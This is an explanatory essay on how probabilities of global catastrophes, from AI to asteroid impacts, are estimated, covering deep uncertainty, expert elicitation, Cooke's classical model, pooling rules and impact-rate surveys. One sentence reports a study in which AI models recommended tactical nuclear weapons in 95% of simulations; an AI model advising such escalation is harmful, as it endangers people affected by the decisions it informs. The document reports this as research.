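# Expert Estimates of AI Risk and of Other Global Catastrophes: How They Are Made and How They Treat Deep Uncertainty

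## What a catastrophe estimate says and what kinds of uncertainty it holds

A global catastrophe is an event that does severe harm to humanity worldwide, but researchers differ on how severe the harm must be. *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2019) defines the term as the collapse of modern global civilization, while others in the field study only human extinction. Researchers usually consider a short list of causes. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, by the US research organisation RAND, covers artificial intelligence (AI), asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes, and gives their likelihoods "where feasible".

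Estimates of likelihood take different forms. For asteroids, the usual form is a return period, the average time between impacts of a given size. An object about 10 km across, like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs, strikes roughly once in a hundred million years, so Physics Today's *The threat from cosmic flotsam* puts the chance in any given year at about one in a hundred million. AI has no return period, and its risk usually appears as a survey figure. For example, Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters are people chosen for their record of accurate short-range forecasts. Some authors decline to give a figure. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, names runaway AI as a case where a probability may be difficult or impossible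 to state, a condition he calls deep uncertainty.

Taken at face value, the AI figure is nearly four thousand times the chance of a Chicxulub-scale impact over a century. How informative that ratio is depends on how each estimate was made.

### The parts of an estimate

A probability of catastrophe means little unless its author specifies five things: the event, the threshold of harm, the period, the conditions and the source of the number. In the AI figure, the event is a catastrophe caused by AI, the threshold is extinction, the period runs to 2100, and the source is the median answer from a group of forecasters. Forecasters often leave the conditions unstated. They may assume that governments will regulate AI, or that no other disaster will come first. Forecasters who make different assumptions are answering different questions, even if the wording they were given is the same.

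The threshold for a catastrophe can easily change between sources, or within one. *Global existential risks*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, quotes US legislation that reserves "existential risk" for outcomes that would result in human extinction. The legislation's "global catastrophic risk" requires only events that "significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would clearly meet the second definition but not the first. Even a careful author can switch between thresholds. Lohn first gives the probability of existential catastrophe from AI as 0.25 for a "concerned" group and 0.001 for a "skeptic" group, but some pages later describes the same 0.25 as a probability of extinction. Existential catastrophe is the broader term because it also includes a permanent loss of humanity's prospects with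 people still alive, so a person could reasonably give it a higher probability.

Asteroid estimates also depend on the information they are conditioned on. Scientific American's *Asteroid Collision* reports older estimates from the US National Research Council that, on average over the long run, an object 140 metres across hits the Earth every 30,000 years or so and one a kilometre across every 700,000 years. NASA had by then found about 85% of the near-Earth objects a kilometre or more in size, and none of those would hit the Earth. Given these findings, the estimated chance of a one-kilometre impact in the coming century should be well below the long-run average, even though the event, threshold and period are unchanged.

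Nobody has data on past collapses of global civilization, but Baum lists other sources an analyst can use: near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis, the physics of a collision, signs that a risk is rising or falling, and the opinions of specialists. Most estimates mix several of these, in proportions that vary a great deal from risk to risk.

### Frequency and degree of belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) surveys several philosophical accounts of what a probability is, two of which matter most here. On the frequency account, a probability is the share of cases in some class that have a given feature. On the degree-of-belief account, it measures how confident a rational person is that something is true.

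The frequency reading suits asteroid impact rates well because astronomers have a large and growing class of objects to count. Surveys find new near-Earth objects every night (Nugent 2025, *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*). The National Academies give average intervals between collisions for objects from about 3 metres to 9 kilometres across, with an uncertainty of roughly a factor of two at each size.

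The frequency reading fails for events that happen only once. A coin tossed once has a heads frequency of 0 or 1, whatever its bias. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. Richard von Mises, who defended a strict frequency theory, accordingly held that the probability of a particular person's death has no meaning. By that standard, the probability of human extinction this century has no meaning either, because there is only one humanity and one twenty-first century. The absence of past global catastrophes is also a poor guide to the risk. Baum points to an observation selection effect. If a global catastrophe had happened earlier, there might be nobody alive to note it, so survivors will tend to find none in their past even where the danger was high.

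An analyst can try to estimate the probability of a single event by placing it in a reference class, a set of past cases that supplies a base rate. But every event belongs to many classes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a philosopher who wants to know his chance of living to 80. He is a man, a non-smoker and a professor with two vowels in his surname, and each of these classes has its own survival rate. An AI catastrophe could be classed with new technologies, none of which has caused human extinction, or with species that met a more capable competitor, some of which went extinct. The estimate depends mostly on which class the analyst chooses, and counting past cases cannot show which class is right.

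The remaining interpretation is degree of belief, which Bruno de Finetti defined through betting. A person's probability for an event is the price at which they would buy or sell a claim that pays one dollar if the event happens. Someone with a probability of 0.0038 would trade that claim at 0.38 cents. The definition gives people a practical reason to follow the rules of probability, because anyone whose prices break them will accept some set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The betting definition works badly for the end of the world, because the winner could not spend the prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a man in Britain who bet that the world would end during the solar eclipse of August 1999 and stood to win a million pounds. The usual fix is to ask what price a person would consider fair, without placing a bet.

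A larger difficulty is that consistency is a weak requirement. One person can assign extinction a probability of 0.9 and another 0.0001, and both can obey every rule of probability. Some philosophers therefore add calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Another test is deference, which is whether other people would adopt the estimate as their own. Most people do this when a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, and readers of a survey median on AI do much the same. But the weather forecaster has a record of past forecasts, and nobody has one for extinctions.

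The two readings overlap. A rational person who knows a relevant frequency will normally adopt it as their degree of belief, so the asteroid rate is also a degree of belief that almost anyone with the data would share. Beliefs about AI risk have to rest on arguments and analogies, which people weigh differently.

### From a yearly rate to a longer period

Some estimates come per year and others per century, and comparing them takes a small calculation. If an event has probability p in any year, the chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − p. The chance of getting through T years is that figure multiplied by itself T times, so the chance of at least one event is

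1 − (1 − p)^T

A 140-metre asteroid hits Earth once every 30,000 years on average, so p = 1/30,000, and the formula gives a probability of 1 − (29,999/30,000)^100, or about 0.33%, for at least one impact in a century. Multiplying p by T gives almost the same answer whenever the product is small, but it overstates the probability over long periods. Over one full return period (here 30,000 years), the chance of at least one impact is about 63%, not 100%, because some periods of that length contain two or more impacts and others contain none.

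The result, 0.33%, is close to the 0.38% for extinction through AI, but the two events would do very different amounts of harm. A 140-metre object would strike with an energy of around 300 megatons of TNT, enough to devastate a region but far too little to end civilization.

The formula assumes that p stays constant and that what happens in one year does not affect the next. This is reasonable for asteroids over a few centuries but doubtful for nuclear war, where Baum treats the decline in relations between Russia and the United States as evidence that the risk itself has changed. When the yearly probabilities differ, the analyst needs a p for every year, and has to multiply the chances of getting through each year, (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) and so on, then subtract the product from 1. Spreading an AI estimate for 2100 evenly over the decades would assume that the systems of 2030 are exactly as dangerous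 as those of 2090, which hardly anybody believes.

### Chance, ignorance and deep uncertainty

Risk analysts distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance variation in a process that people understand. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so evidence could in principle reduce it.

Lohn illustrates the difference with a six-sided die of which the player has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The player could estimate the chance of rolling a star as 1/3, the share of stars among the visible sides. But the player can be sure of only one star, so the evidence guarantees a chance of only 1/6. Since only two sides are known to be blank, as many as four could have stars, and the chance could be as high as 4/6. If the player could see all six sides, the three answers would be the same. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from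 the hidden sides, while the roll would be random even if the player could see every side.

The middle answer assumes that the visible sides are a fair sample of the hidden ones. A player who instead assumes that each hidden side has an even chance of bearing a star expects one and a half more stars and arrives at 5/12, about 42%. Nothing on the die gives the player a reason to prefer either assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a clearer example, a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If every length is equally likely, the chance that a cube's sides are under half a foot is 1/2. If every face area is equally likely, the chance is 1/4, and if every volume is equally likely, it is 1/8. Spreading probability evenly over the possibilities therefore gives different answers depending on how one describes them. Some critics conclude that a person in complete ignorance should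 state a range of probabilities, perhaps the whole range from 0 to 1, or no probability at all.

A few hundred rolls would remove much of the player's ignorance by showing the share of stars. Lohn argues that cyber intrusions are similar because they happen often enough for statistics. Existential risks from AI do not, and he considers ignorance the main form of uncertainty about them. Experiments can reduce only some of that ignorance. In one study he cites, the output of AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. That frequency can be used for the simulations, but it remains unknown how a real crisis would unfold and how far leaders would defer to a machine's advice.

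In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, by calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot, usually because the situation is so unusual that it is "impossible to form a group of instances". A businessman judging a new venture, for example, has no set of similar cases to pool, as an insurer does with house fires. Knight conceded that the distinction may make no practical difference in a single decision, since people express their opinion as odds and act on it anyway. He also thought that a sensible person rarely treats a gamble as completely isolated, because more gambles will follow, except where a whole fortune or a life is at stake. Extinction is the most extreme case of this exception, because no later gambles could make up the loss.

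In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) described the prospect of a European war and the obsolescence of a new invention as uncertain. He saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability for such things: "We simply do not know." Roulette was not uncertain in this sense, and the weather was only moderately so. He added that people who have to act behave as if they had calculated the probabilities.

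The statistician Leonard Savage made the strongest case for the opposing view in 1954, when he showed that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms acts as though they assign definite probabilities to events. If the axioms are right, Knight's distinction matters little. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, responded with a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Offered $100 for drawing red, most people prefer the known urn, which suggests that they think the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn is below one half. Offered $100 for drawing black, they prefer the known urn again, which suggests that they think the same about black. No probabilities fit both choices, because the chances of red and black must add up to one. Savage himself made these choices when Ellsberg tested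 him.

Farber allows that avoiding unknown odds may be irrational in a laboratory, where the subject knows what the urn can contain, but he argues that it is often reasonable elsewhere. When two models of a situation give completely different results, the most likely explanation is that nobody understands the situation, and the truth may match neither model.

Decision analysts now use a broader definition of deep uncertainty than Farber's. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probabilities of its key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. Disagreement alone meets this definition, so the 250-fold gap between Lohn's two groups would qualify even if everyone in both groups felt sure of the answer.

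### Three links

Calling a whole risk deeply uncertain is too coarse, however, because a catastrophe estimate has several steps and people may understand some of them well. Baum's account of the difficulties suggests a division into three links: whether the event occurs, how severe it is, and whether society survives it. Written as a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(severe enough, given the event) × P(society fails, given that severity)

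Deep uncertainty can enter at any link. Astronomers know the rate of asteroid impacts to within about a factor of two, and they know a good deal about severity from the physics of impacts. But Baum asks how resilient modern civilization is to extreme catastrophes and what would follow a collapse, and finds no clear answers. If the chance that society fails after a given impact could be anywhere from 1% to 100%, the final estimate has a hundredfold range even before the uncertainty in the impact rate is included.

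Climate change is uncertain at other points. Farber cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses the term "deep uncertainty" for the collapse of West Antarctic ice above 3°C of warming and finds no robust range for global economic damage. For nuclear war, the uncertainty starts with whether one will occur, since scholars disagree about how close past incidents came to war. For AI, all three links are uncertain.

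The division also changes the comparison between asteroids and AI. A return period covers only the occurrence of an impact, whereas a survey figure for extinction through AI covers the whole chain of events leading to extinction. To compare the two, an analyst must multiply the asteroid rate by the chance that an impact of that size kills everyone, which can only lower it. The ratio of nearly four thousand to one between the AI and asteroid figures would then grow, but no geological record can show by how much.

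## How experts' judgements are turned into probabilities

Every catastrophe estimate relies partly on judgement, because the available records and physics never settle every question. A researcher can email a few colleagues and ask for a number, but a more careful method is expert elicitation, a planned procedure for obtaining experts' judgements as probabilities or ranges and combining them. The plan matters because the result can change substantially depending on both how the organiser questions the experts and how the organiser combines their answers.

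*Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes one exercise from start to finish. In July 2014, O'Hagan ran a workshop for a UK government project on how many long-term physical illnesses people aged 85 and over would have in 2035. A panel on pandemics or AI could go through much the same steps.

### From the question to a private estimate

The organiser first picks the experts. O'Hagan recommends four to eight, which is usually enough to cover the range of opinion, and advises against anyone who will not listen to the others or who will defer to one of them. His own panel had a statistician, a director of public health, a health service officer, a policy analyst and an epidemiologist. The choice of panel can settle the result. The estimates for AI from Lohn's "concerned" and "skeptic" groups differ 250-fold, so an organiser could roughly predict the answer by recruiting from only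 one of them.

The panel then has to agree on what the question means, which can be hard for catastrophes because some experts reject the question itself. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes an unpublished elicitation in which David Manheim asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. The experts disputed whether this could ever happen. Manheim pointed out that other natural events could be catastrophic, challenged them to give a fundamental reason why a disease could not be, and had them think through what properties such a disease would need. He then got useful answers and a reasonable degree of consensus, whereas an emailed questionnaire might have returned little but zeros. One expert still thought such a disease impossible, but now gave the reason that public health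 measures would always be enough to prevent it.

O'Hagan has experts review a dossier of the relevant evidence before they give any numbers. This helps them consider evidence they might otherwise neglect, because people tend to give too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind, often recent work or their own. The experts also receive training and practise on another question. In his workshop, these preparations took the whole morning, and the panel reached the real question at 14:15. Beard and colleagues cite evidence that a few hours of training can teach most people to judge their own uncertainty reliably, but few of the people who have published personal estimates of existential risk report having had such training.

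Each expert then writes down an estimate in private. The order of the questions matters, because people anchor on numbers they have just seen. O'Hagan asked about 180 people on his courses how probable it was that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims in the 2011 census, and how probable it was that they had more than 2 million. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both. He therefore gives experts no numbers in his workshops. They start with the lowest and highest values they find plausible, so that any anchoring pulls in both directions. Then they give the median, the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below, and then the quartiles, which divide each half into two equally likely parts.

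O'Hagan prefers quartiles to a 95% range because people have little feel for the difference between 95% and near certainty. He asked one class to imagine driving a passenger to Heathrow airport. Some students first gave a journey time they were 95% confident of not exceeding, while others first gave a time they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. Both groups' first answers averaged about 90 minutes. The sample was small, but the result is worrying for catastrophe estimates, where the whole disagreement may be between a 1% chance and a 0.1% chance.

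### What happens after the first estimate

A one-shot survey ends once respondents have given their private estimates. It can reach hundreds of people cheaply, and many of their errors cancel out if those errors are independent rather than shared. Beard and colleagues point out that respondents often fill in these surveys at conferences, in close-knit fields where people already know each other's views. Respondents also have no chance to learn that somebody else has better evidence or has read the question differently.

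The Delphi technique, which RAND developed in the 1950s, adds feedback. The organiser collects estimates and reasons, circulates an anonymous summary, asks people with extreme answers to justify them, and repeats the process at least once. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior figure to sway the group, but participants can still drift towards the majority just to fit in. What counts as agreement is also unclear. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, report thresholds from 51% to 80% of respondents. The European Food Safety Authority avoids this problem by fixing the number of rounds and averaging the final answers. Its first attempt failed because the experts had either not read or not understood the emailed instructions.

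In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts make a first estimate alone, discuss their differences with the help of a facilitator, and then make a second estimate, again alone and anonymously. They don't have to agree, and the organiser combines the second estimates with a formula. This keeps most of the benefit of discussion while reducing the pressure to conform. But discussion sometimes splits a group into camps and moves it towards its members' most extreme views.

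In SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework that O'Hagan used, the experts discuss the question and then agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer of the discussion would hold. This removes the need for a formula to combine their judgements, but it demands a lot of the facilitator, who has to restrain dominant speakers, draw out quiet ones and notice when two people are making the same argument. O'Hagan concedes that the result may be a compromise that none of the experts believes.

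Forecasting tournaments also score participants on their accuracy. The Good Judgement Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, had over 2,000 people forecast world events and gave each a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). The best performers became known as superforecasters. The project also trained people and put them in teams, which made them more accurate. But a forecast can be scored only once the outcome is known, and Beard and colleagues note that the superforecasters' advantage shrank considerably on questions more than 12 months ahead. A forecast of extinction by 2100 covers a much longer period.

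*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) concedes that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk and proposes adding reciprocal scoring and questions about early warning signs that will come true or fail within a few years. In reciprocal scoring, the organiser randomly splits highly accurate forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. Forecasters can therefore get a score on a 25-year question within days. However, two teams with the same mistaken view would predict each other perfectly. The paper calls reciprocal scoring a silver standard, to be trusted only where it demonstrably reduces noise or bias or helps to predict real events.

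No one knows which of these procedures is most accurate. O'Hagan says that to find out, researchers would have to randomly assign many genuine experts to different protocols and test them on many questions whose answers later became known, and nobody has considered that practical.

### Cooke's classical model

These procedures leave open whether some experts deserve more weight than others. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing the experts first. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes his "classical model" and reviews 45 panels that used it, on subjects including volcanoes, the SARS virus and the consequences of nuclear accidents.

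Experts answer the questions of interest and also test questions from the same field. The organiser knows the answers to the test questions or will soon learn them. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives the example of a panel on vaccination in 2030. A good test question would be the share of children who are unvaccinated, as given in an official report due the following month. The test questions need to come from the experts' own field because performance on general-knowledge questions does not predict performance in that field.

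For every question the expert gives three values: a 5th percentile, which the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a 95th percentile, which it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These cut the possible values into four intervals. If the expert judges uncertainty perfectly, the true answers will fall into the intervals in the proportions

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

Let s be the proportions in which the answers to N test questions actually fell. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds

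2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The sum is zero when s equals p and grows as they diverge. The score is approximately the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

For example, an expert might give percentiles for ten test questions, with one of the correct answers falling below the 5th percentile, four between the 5th percentile and the median, four between the median and the 95th percentile, and one above the 95th. The two outer intervals each contribute 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05), and the two inner ones each contribute 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), for a total of about 0.044. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.89. The expert's score is 0.83, because a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 0.89 about 83% of the time. This is the highest possible score with ten questions, since a perfect match would require half an answer in each outer interval.

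A second expert has counts of 4, 1, 2 and 3, so seven of the ten answers fell outside ranges that should have contained nine. The sum is about 1.06, the test statistic is 21.1, and the score is about 0.0001. Very wide ranges also lower the score, but by much less. An expert whose ranges contain all ten answers, with five on each side of the median, scores 0.55.

Small differences between scores mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical ranges for ten questions and differed only in four medians. The first expert got those four medians exactly right and scored 0.39, while the second scored 0.83. The first scored lower because an answer equal to the median counts as falling in the interval below it, which left that interval with too many answers. The chi-square distribution is also a poor approximation with only ten questions. Hanea and Nane suggest reading the scores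 coarsely, treating anything above about 0.05 as acceptable, and would like at least 15 test questions where time allows.

Calibration alone would favour experts who hedge, so the model also measures how informative each expert is. The analyst takes the full range of the panel's answers, extends it slightly at both ends, and calculates the share rᵢ that each of the expert's four intervals covers. The information score for a question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), and the analyst averages these scores over all the questions. If the extended range is 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.1, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55.

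An expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off. The analyst then rescales the weights to add up to one. Suppose the first expert above has an information score of 0.55 and the second, who missed seven answers, has 1.1. The first still gets about 4,000 times the weight of the second. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one at which the combined distribution scores best on the test questions. In 15 of the 45 panels, this left one expert with all the weight. The combined forecasts have usually scored better than a plain average. Under this rule, experts maximise their expected weight over many questions by stating what they really believe.

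Cooke and Goossens hold that a problem suits expert judgement only if relevant theories and measurements exist, even though nobody can measure the quantity itself. By this standard, experts can judge a chemical's toxicity to humans, because there are data from other species, but not the inclinations of a god. Among global catastrophes, supervolcanoes and pandemics seem closer to the chemical, since experts can be tested on smaller eruptions and outbreaks. For AI, an organiser could test people on near-term technical milestones, but Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to tell how success at those relates to success at long-range forecasts.

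The model is also technically hard to apply to extinction, because it is for continuous quantities, such as deaths or metres of sea level, whereas extinction either happens or does not. Cooke proposed a version for the probabilities of events, but Hanea and Nane report that it has rarely been used and needs many more test questions.

Where no suitable test questions exist, Cooke and Goossens advise a more modest goal. One option is what they call a census, which only describes the spread of opinion in a field. If only one in a hundred experts in the field shares the view of an outlier on a panel of five, it can be right for a census to give that outlier a weight of 1/100 rather than 1/5. Surveys on AI risk are censuses in this sense, because they can show what a group of researchers believes but don't test whether those beliefs deserve trust.

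### Pooling the answers

Unless the experts agree on a joint answer, someone has to pool their probabilities into one. When the probabilities are small, the choice of formula can affect the result more than anything the experts said in the discussion. For example, Lohn's two figures for existential catastrophe from AI are 0.1% and 25%, and their arithmetic mean is about 12.6%. Another common choice is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 1 to 999 and 1 to 3, or about 0.001 and 0.333. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives odds of 0.0183, which is a probability of about 1.8%, or one seventh of the arithmetic mean.

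The arithmetic mean is the probability a person should accept if one of the two groups is right and each is equally likely to be. High estimates dominate it, so if the skeptics lowered their figure from 0.1% to 0.01%, the mean would hardly move. The geometric mean of odds gives a tenfold change in the odds the same weight whether the odds are high or low, so the same revision would cut the pooled figure to about 0.6%. A single expert who answered zero would bring it to zero.

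Surveys usually report the median, which ignores extreme answers but can be unstable when opinion falls into two camps. In a panel of nine with five skeptics at 0.1% and four concerned members at 25%, the median is 0.1%. If a concerned member replaced one of the skeptics, the median would rise to 25%, while the arithmetic mean would rise only from 11% to 14%.

Multiplying experts' median estimates can also give a different result from multiplying each expert's estimates and then taking the median. Suppose three experts put the chance of superintelligent AI at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 10%, 50% and 90% respectively. Both medians are 50%, so their product is 25%. But multiplying each expert's two estimates gives 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. Beard and colleagues warn of this problem, which affects any estimate that multiplies survey medians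 along a chain of events.

The way experts' ranges are combined also matters. If one expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 5, 15 and 25, and another's are 40, 50 and 60, averaging them percentile by percentile gives 22.5, 32.5 and 42.5. That range is as narrow as each expert's own, and most of it covers values that both think unlikely. Averaging the two distributions instead preserves the disagreement, with one peak around 15 and another around 50. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that combining percentiles rather than distributions increased prediction error, especially when all experts had equal weight.

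No formula is likely to settle how experts' answers should be pooled. O'Hagan cites a result by Simon French that no fixed pooling rule can meet two reasonable consistency requirements at once. He also asks whose probability a pooled figure represents, since it may not match the belief of anyone on the panel. Published estimates should at least come with the pooling rule and the individual answers, so that readers can pool them differently.

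### Which methods researchers have used for which hazards

Elicitation is only one way to estimate a probability. In *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, Tonn and Stiefel (2013) argued that no existing estimate of extinction risk used a rigorous method, and compared seven candidates. In one, the assessor imagines a way humanity might die out, judges what share of all possible futures it represents, and repeats this until there are no scenarios left. In another, called evidential reasoning, the assessor states how strongly each piece of evidence supports survival and how strongly it supports extinction, and the two figures need not add up to 100%. For example, evidence of human adaptability might give 30% support to survival over the next thousand years and 10% to extinction, leaving 60% uncommitted.

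Beard and colleagues then collected 67 quantified claims that researchers had made about 13 kinds of hazard, sorted the methods behind them into ten types, and rated each type informally on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence, uncertainty is how well it handles what remains unknown, accessibility is how easily a small research group can apply it, and utility is how useful the results are for policy. The table shows the ratings and uses they report.

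| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low | Existential risk overall |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low | Volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, space weather, particle physics, asteroids |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Nuclear war, AI |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium | None |
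| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High | Pandemics, climate change, asteroids |
| Individual opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low | Existential risk overall, climate change, asteroids, nuclear war |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | AI, nuclear war, existential risk overall |
| Weighted pooling | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low | None |
| Structured elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Pandemics, nuclear war, existential risk overall |
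| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Existential risk overall |

Analytical arguments use almost no evidence about particular hazards. The best known is the doomsday argument, which infers how long humanity will last from our position in its history. Different versions give estimates ranging from a 20% chance of extinction in the next century to a chance below 2.5% over the next 5,100 years. A fault tree works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and a Bayesian network does the same while allowing for causes that influence each other. Prediction markets, where people trade on an outcome, have the same problem as de Finetti's bets, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings from a bet on extinction.

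Part of the contrast between AI and asteroids in the hazards column seems to come from method. Asteroid researchers had impact records and astronomical models, while the estimates for AI came only from surveys and a fault tree. Every AI source in the review relied at least partly on opinion, compared with 45% of sources overall, and none had used structured elicitation. AI had the thinnest record of the hazards and some of the least careful questioning of experts, and Beard and colleagues named it as a prime candidate for Delphi or a similar procedure. At the time, no superforecasters had tried to estimate the chance of human extinction. They have since, and the 0.38% median for AI is one of the results.

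Tonn and Stiefel propose combining the methods by showing a panel the results of all of them before it makes an overall judgement. Beard and colleagues object that this would blur quite different perspectives into one and discourage people from doing the separate studies at all. Their objection seems right for AI, because a panel that had just seen the survey medians would probably anchor on them.

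Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), replied to the review in a paper that he summarises in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. His first point is about severity. Beard and colleagues set out to study only how likely the hazards are, but most of the studies in the review don't estimate the second of the three links, the chance that a war or an eruption would be severe enough to count as an existential catastrophe. By Baum's reasoning, these studies don't give that probability, only the probability of a nuclear war or an eruption.

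Baum also noticed that the methods rated as giving better results tend to be harder to use. Weighted pooling, which includes Cooke's model, is an exception because it is hard to use and still rates no better than a plain survey. Beard and colleagues gave it low marks because nobody can test experts on unprecedented events. Since good estimates take so much effort, Baum doubts that a number is always worth having. An action that reduces a risk and has no downside is a good idea whatever the size of the risk, and decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from the final figure.

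In their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accept that there is a trade-off between rigour and ease of use, but argue that the field could easily improve on both. Their original review had already pointed to two easy improvements, writing down the reasoning behind an estimate and saying how uncertain it is. They attribute the failure to do this mainly to concern for reputation, because admitting uncertainty makes an author look less credible and showing the reasoning makes mistakes easier for others to find.

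## Asteroids and supervolcanoes: estimates from the geological and astronomical record

Researchers can use physical evidence instead of expert polls to estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth and how often supervolcanoes erupt. Astronomers count the asteroids that could hit, and geologists count the eruptions that left deposits. Both counts are incomplete, so both groups have to estimate how much they have missed. For supervolcanoes, the estimated frequency depends more on this correction than on the count.

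### From sky surveys to an impact rate

An impact rate is the number of asteroids of a given size near the Earth's orbit multiplied by the average chance that each one hits the Earth in a given year. Nugent's team estimated both for asteroids at least 140 metres across. Surveys had found 10,502 of these by mid-2023. Published estimates of the share found range from 38% to 55%, and the team used 46%, which implies a total of about 22,800. To find the chance of a hit, they simulated five million asteroids over 150 years, and three struck the Earth. That is 3/(5,000,000 × 150), or 4 in a billion, per asteroid per year. Multiplying by 22,800 gives 9.1 in 100,000 per year, or about one impact every 11,000 years. Two simulated hits instead of three would have given a rate of 6 in 100,000 per year, and four would have given 12 in 100,000.

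The undiscovered share is hard to estimate because telescopes find bright asteroids more easily than dark ones of the same size. Nesvorný and colleagues (2024), in *NEOMOD 3*, give an example in which a quarter of all asteroids are dark, but only 2.5% of those found by a visible-light survey are. They correct for this with data from an infrared space telescope, which detects an asteroid's heat. They estimate that there are about 20,000 near-Earth asteroids over 140 metres, which hit Earth about once every 20,000 years on average, and 830 over a kilometre, which hit about once every 640,000 years.

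Nugent lists eight estimates for the 140-metre class, going back to 1941, that range from 1 to 50 in 100,000 per year. The National Academies' factor of two looks optimistic given that spread, although some of the figures are rounded to a power of ten and the three latest are 4, 4 and 9 in 100,000. Nugent sees no clear trend over time and infers that the undiscovered asteroids move much like the known ones, because otherwise the estimates should have shifted as discoveries accumulated. Objects from outside the solar system could be an exception. Comets are harder to count than asteroids, but RAND estimates that they are less than 1% as likely to hit the Earth.

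Repeating the calculation for every size gives a size-frequency curve. RAND's rounded figures are one impact about every 100 years for objects 30 metres across, every 100,000 years for 300 metres and every 10 million years for 3 km. Interpolating between the intervals in *NEOMOD 3* gives about 80,000 years at 300 metres and just under 10 million at 3 km, both close to RAND's figures, but 500 years or more at 30 metres, which is at least five times RAND's figure.

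The curve is least certain for the smallest objects. Nesvorný and colleagues expect a 10-metre object to hit Earth about every 40 years, while fireball records suggest one every 10 years, a mismatch they call a problem. *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025) reports estimates of this interval ranging from 2–3 years to 20–40 years. Objects of this size are far too small to threaten civilization.

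Craters on the Moon provide a separate check. A one-kilometre asteroid leaves a lunar crater about 20 km wide, so researchers can use a model of asteroids to predict the number of craters. The prediction from *NEOMOD 3* falls roughly between two published crater counts. The check is weakest for the largest impacts, because young lunar surfaces have too few big craters to count and old surfaces may have been hit by a different population of asteroids.

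### Asteroid 2024 YR4

An impact rate describes asteroids in general, but once astronomers have found a particular asteroid, they can calculate its own chance of hitting the Earth, which can change within days. In December 2024 they discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across. By 27 January 2025, its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 had passed 1%. According to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026), this made it the first asteroid since Apophis, about twenty years earlier, to rise above level 2 on the Torino scale, which ranks impact threats from 0 to 10. *2024 YR4* (2026) reports that the probability peaked at 3.1% before more observations ruled out the impact.

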